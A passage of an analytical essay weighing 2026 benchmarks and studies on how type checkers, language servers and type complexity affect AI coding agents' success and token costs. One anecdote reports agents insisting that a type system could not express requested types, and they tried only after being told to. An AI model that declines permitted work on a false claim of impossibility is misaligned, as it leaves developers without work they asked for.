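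But Google develops Go, and Balahan is Go's product manager. They offer no measurements of agents, and one example they give is wrong, that Go won't compile code that leaves a variable uninitialized. Go compiles such code and gives the variable a default value, which is zero for a number, so a product may be free if an agent doesn't set its price.

Not everyone likes the trend towards simpler or more popular languages. Duncan (2026) objects that AI is pushing developers to settle on TypeScript, and calls it "the new Blub". Blub is the essayist Paul Graham's name for a middling language whose users can't see what they are missing in more powerful ones. Duncan is concerned with what programmers lose by settling, which doesn't contradict Ronacher's observations about agents. But Duncan thinks TypeScript isn't expressive enough, while Ronacher thinks some of its libraries use its expressiveness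 far too much.

A few people in the Hacker News thread had tried agents with more expressive languages. One wouldn't bother with Claude Code unless the project was in Haskell, which has a powerful and strict type system. Another found that Haskell's compiler almost always got the agent to working code, but that the code was bloated. A third used Scala, which also has a powerful type system, and their agent sometimes wrote code that didn't compile even for very simple jobs. A commenter who had collected every Hacker News comment about using language models with Rust said about half were positive and half negative.

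## Do experiments support his claims?

In 2026, developers and researchers properly tested how agents handle types. Their results are relevant to much of what Ronacher had noticed about type checks, language servers and Go. There is far less evidence on complicated types, his main subject.

### Type checks while the agent works

In Ronacher's tests, adding a type check made the agent perform worse. The developers of Pyrefly, a Python type checker from Meta, ran a more systematic version of this comparison and presented it at a conference in May 2026. Agents attempted programming tasks with and without a type checker, and tests determined whether each attempt succeeded.

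Some tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects such as Django, most of which have few type annotations. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3 for these tasks. It used Claude Opus for the other tasks, which came from Meta's own code, where there are many more annotations. The team wrote a simple agent instead of using Claude Code or Codex to control when and how the model received type errors.

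On Meta's code, the type checker raised the agent's success rate from 79.6% to 83.9%, according to bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap* (2026). The agent also took 21% fewer steps and finished 14% faster. On SWE-bench Verified, the checker made no meaningful difference.

Pyrefly's developers concluded that type checking helps an agent only when the code is well typed. That's plausible, but the two benchmarks also used different models and different checkers (the older Pyre for Meta's code), and either difference could explain the result. The developers suggest repeating the test on well-typed open-source code. The talk doesn't give the number of Meta tasks. If there were 500 and the two sets of runs were independent, a gap of at least 4.3 points would occur by chance about one time in 13.

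Running the type checker after every edit and sending the errors to the model in a separate message worked best. Only telling a model that it could run a type checker had little effect. Running the check once at the end was too late, because the models never went back to fix anything. Even a report of zero errors was useful, because it stopped the agent from repeatedly verifying the same work.

These findings contradict Ronacher's claim that a type check makes an agent worse, at least for well-typed code. They also weaken his objection that checking after every edit uses even more context. Pyrefly's results don't include token counts, but an agent that takes 21% fewer steps would have to add about 27% more text per step to use as much context.

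Other findings agree with him. Ronacher and the Pyrefly team both found that late checks worked badly, although his agent got stuck trying to fix the errors and Pyrefly's ignored them. Both also saw type errors distract an agent. Pyrefly's would fix imports and missing attributes in neighboring code instead of the assigned bug, but this happened in code with too few types, whereas Ronacher blames types that are too complicated. In Pyrefly's tests, Claude tried to fix every error it saw, while GPT often ignored errors unless the team's software pushed it to address them. Ronacher was mostly using Claude in mid-2025, so Claude's habit may explain some of his trouble.

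### What types cost

Yusuke Endoh's *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, a benchmark from March 2026, gives the most direct figures on cost. Endoh had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, write a small version of the version-control program Git. It built four commands from scratch in the first phase and added four more in the second. It went through both phases 20 times in each of 15 setups, for a total of 600 runs, counting each phase as a run. Two setups added a strict type checker that the language doesn't require, mypy for Python and Steep for Ruby.

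| Setup | Runs that passed the tests | Average time, both phases | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 40 of 40 | 73 s | $0.36 |
| Ruby with Steep | 40 of 40 | 187 s | $0.84 |
| Python | 40 of 40 | 75 s | $0.38 |
| Python with mypy | 40 of 40 | 125 s | $0.57 |
| JavaScript | 40 of 40 | 81 s | $0.39 |
| TypeScript | 40 of 40 | 133 s | $0.62 |
| Go | 40 of 40 | 102 s | $0.50 |
| Java | 40 of 40 | 115 s | $0.50 |
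| Rust | 38 of 40 | 114 s | $0.54 |
| Haskell | 39 of 40 | 174 s | $0.74 |

TypeScript cost 59% more than JavaScript, and Python cost 50% more with mypy than without. Ronacher said that adding types in TypeScript at least didn't seem to do any harm. Here it didn't hurt test results, but it did take more time and money. His complaint that type checks use up an agent's resources looks right for this task.

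Writing annotations accounts for only part of the extra cost. The TypeScript programs were 25% longer than the JavaScript ones, much less than the difference in cost. Endoh thinks the model probably also spends more tokens reasoning about types (InfoQ, 2026). Project setup accounts for some of the extra time, since TypeScript took 94% longer than JavaScript in the first phase but only 40% longer in the second. Mypy's time overhead rose from 60% in the first phase to 74% in the second.

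Go cost about a third more than Python in Endoh's benchmark, which doesn't fit Ronacher's strong preference for Go. But Ronacher had counted how often an agent's programs worked, and both languages passed every time in the benchmark. Go and Java, the two languages Ronacher singled out for praise, were the cheapest of those with static types. He also found that agents did better in Go than in Rust. Go had better averages than Rust in Endoh's benchmark too, but the Rust times varied so much that the difference could be chance. Types can't fully explain these costs, because Perl, Lua and Scheme have no static types and all cost more than Go, at $0.55 to $0.60.

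The task was too easy to show whether types make an agent's code more reliable, since 597 of the 600 runs passed. The finished programs were only about 200 to 500 lines long and used no outside libraries, so the agent never had to work with types like TanStack Router's. Endoh, who helps develop Ruby and warns readers of that bias, accepts that static types may be worthwhile in larger programs.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of one production codebase, offers a hint of this. When its developers switched from a cloud model to a weaker one on their own hardware, the share of Python commits that fixed earlier problems rose from 48.4% to 86.8%. For TypeScript, it rose only from 41.7% to 63.3%. The study's explanation is that the compiler caught some of the weaker model's errors before they became separate repairs. But the study didn't compare the same tasks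 in both languages, and the difference between the languages wasn't statistically significant either before or after the switch.

### Type systems or familiarity?

A larger study controlled for task difficulty. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) gave five models 100 programming-contest problems to solve in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for 2,000 runs in total. "Tokenmaxxing" means deliberately increasing AI use, which the researchers don't recommend. The agent could see all the tests and had up to 40 turns. OCaml, like Haskell, has a strict and expressive type system that infers most types.

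The researchers fitted a statistical model with a separate baseline for each problem, so it compares programming languages on the same problem. The table shows how many output tokens each AI model used in each language relative to Python.

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
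| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

Gemma's figures for Java and Rust are close enough to 1 that the difference from Python could be due to chance. Every other figure is a real increase over Python. Accuracy was mostly similar across languages, except that Gemma did much worse in OCaml.

Gemma's OCaml runs look a lot like the loops Ronacher described. Ninety-two percent of its failed attempts didn't compile. On one problem it cycled through the same type errors, at times resubmitting identical code, and got stuck 14 times. When it identified the error, its original algorithm compiled and passed every test.

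These loops also filled the context. Gemma's median OCaml run used about 85,000 input tokens, compared with fewer than 10,000 in Python. The stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used only about 20% more in OCaml than in Python, and they rarely got stuck.

None of this shows that OCaml's type system is to blame, because models have also been trained on much less OCaml than Python or Java. The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, contains around 200 GB each of Python and Java, 12 GB of Rust and even less OCaml. Wu and colleagues think that proprietary training data probably has similar proportions. A model trained on little OCaml will make more mistakes in its syntax and standard functions as well as its types, and all of these stop a program from compiling. GPT-5.5 worked in Python first on 27% of the OCaml problems, which suggests that it could solve them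 more easily in Python.

Java is a more useful comparison because it is about as common as Python in The Stack v2. Four of the five models still used 18% to 34% more tokens in Java than in Python, so the amount of training data doesn't seem to explain all of the difference. Java's types may account for some of it, but Java programs are also longer.

The study didn't include Go or TypeScript, so it doesn't show whether Go suits agents better than TypeScript does. Its contest problems also didn't involve large libraries with elaborate types.

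### Language servers

Ronacher found language servers slow and wasteful of context. In a small preliminary study, *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) compared the token use of two agents. One searched for text with grep, a standard command-line tool, and the other could use a language server to look up where the code defines or uses a name.

The agent had to identify which file needed changing for each of six issues in a Python library. The server increased token use by 6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 118% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reduced token use by 26% for the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which used far more tokens than the others without the server. When the models could choose between the tools, they used the server at most 6% of the time.

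The server did better when the agent had to list every place that calls a function. With Opus, all the places it listed were correct, compared with 76% of those found with grep, which also matches comments and unrelated names. But it used 19% more tokens and found no more of the true calls. The models chose the server for this task about half the time, although Ronacher thought they tended to avoid it. In Hono, a TypeScript project where many function names also appear in unrelated text, the server improved accuracy more and reduced token use by 12%.

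When renaming a function across several files, the agent succeeded every time with grep, 67% of the time with a server that returned only locations, and 83% of the time with one that also returned the surrounding code. The server doesn't count mentions in comments as uses of the function, so the agent left some old names behind. The server also took about 15 seconds to load a project of just 19 files, which fits Ronacher's complaint about speed.

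Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had better results in *SWE-Master*. They tested two models on SWE-bench Verified with a language server and software that simplified the server's output. The success rate rose from 68.4% to 70.4% for MiniMax-M2.1 and from 66.2% to 67.6% for GLM-4.7, and both models took slightly fewer turns. But the larger gain is only ten issues out of 500, so both gains could be luck.

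They also trained their own model on successful sessions in which an agent used the server. The trained model used 23.7% fewer input tokens and 17.5% fewer turns, while its success rate barely changed, from 61.4% to 61.0%. This fits Ronacher's guess that models had too little training with language servers to use them well. But Song and colleagues warn that the extra training itself accounts for some of the savings. To find out how much, they would need to train another copy of the model on similar sessions without the server.

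Both studies used the language server to find code, and neither tested how an agent copes with the type errors the server reports. Pyrefly's experiment comes closer. It gave the model fresh type errors after every edit, as a language server could, and this helped in well-typed code.

### Where the 94% figure comes from

GitHub's case for typed languages relies on the statistic that 94% of compilation errors in model-written code were type-check failures. GitHub asks readers to imagine how much their projects would improve "if 94% of your failures went away".

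The figure comes from Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*. They had six open-weight models, the largest with 34 billion parameters, write short TypeScript functions without an agent to run and correct the code. When the compiler rejected a program, the cause was a type error 94% of the time and a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, the rest of the time.

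But most of the programs that failed did compile. For instance, Qwen2.5 32B wrote 636 programs for one set of problems, and about 130 failed. Only 17 of those failed to compile, all because of type errors, and the rest failed the tests. If all 17 had worked, the model's success rate would have risen from 79.6% to about 82%.

Mündler and colleagues also tested what happens when a model can't make most type errors. Their method blocks any piece of code that would make a correctly typed program impossible. It cut compilation errors by more than half. The number of correct programs rose by only 3.5% when the models wrote new code, but by 37% when they had to repair programs that hadn't compiled. Without the method, many models struggled to fix compiler errors. This supports Ronacher's observation, though the models were older and weaker than the ones he used.

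*Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) reports a lower share, citing earlier studies in which type errors accounted for 33.6% of failed programs. That is still a large share, but neither it nor the 94% shows that the same models would do better in a typed language than in an untyped one. Plain JavaScript would look best by this measure because it has no type check to fail.

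*MultiPL-E* (2022) offers better evidence that type errors matter. It tested Codex, an early OpenAI model (not the later agent of the same name). Skipping type checks on the model's TypeScript programs didn't significantly raise the share that passed the tests, so most of the programs that the checker rejected had real bugs.

### Has anyone tested complicated types?

No known experiment varies how complicated the types are while keeping the language and the tasks the same. Ronacher's central claim therefore remains untested.

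The closest test is another experiment in *MultiPL-E*, which replaced all the types in TypeScript function signatures with `any`. Codex's performance fell by 2.5%, a small but statistically significant drop. Removing type annotations from Python had no significant effect. The TypeScript result suggests that precise types gave the model some useful information, which is a point against making types too rough. But these short exercises used simple types, such as a list of numbers, so the result provides little evidence about conditional types.

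*TypyBench* (2025) had models add missing types to Python projects and scored how closely these matched the originals. It reports separate scores by how deeply the types are nested (a list of dictionaries of strings is more deeply nested than a list of strings). In one project, the score fell from 0.43 out of 1 for the simplest types to 0.15 at the third level and zero at the fourth. The pattern is less regular in other projects, and in some, deeper types score higher. Working out a missing type is also a different task from reading one that a library's developers have written.

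Mündler and colleagues describe a case where TypeScript's rules caught out a model in very ordinary code. This is a simplified version:

```ts
numbers.reduce((acc, n) => { acc.push(n); return acc; }, []);
```

The code copies numbers into a new list, which starts out empty. TypeScript infers that the empty list can never hold anything, so it rejects the code that adds a number. Declaring the list as `acc: number[]` fixes the problem. The researchers say this behavior often confuses expert developers too. It is a good example of why Ronacher came to prefer explicit types to inferred ones, but it is a single case.

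A story from the conference where Pyrefly's team presented its results seems closer to his experience with TanStack Router. Avik Chaudhuri of Meta had been developing types that track the dimensions of arrays in machine-learning code. According to bernat.tech, when Chaudhuri's team asked agents to add these types to new code, the agents insisted that the type system couldn't express them, and Chaudhuri had to tell them to try anyway. The types are complicated, but they are also too new to be in the models' training data, so either their complexity or their newness could have caused the trouble.

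To test Ronacher's claim directly, someone could take a TypeScript library with complicated types, write a second set of declaration files with simpler ones, and have agents attempt the same tasks with each set. TypeScript erases types before the code runs, so the library would behave identically in both cases, and any consistent difference in success or token use would have to come from the types.
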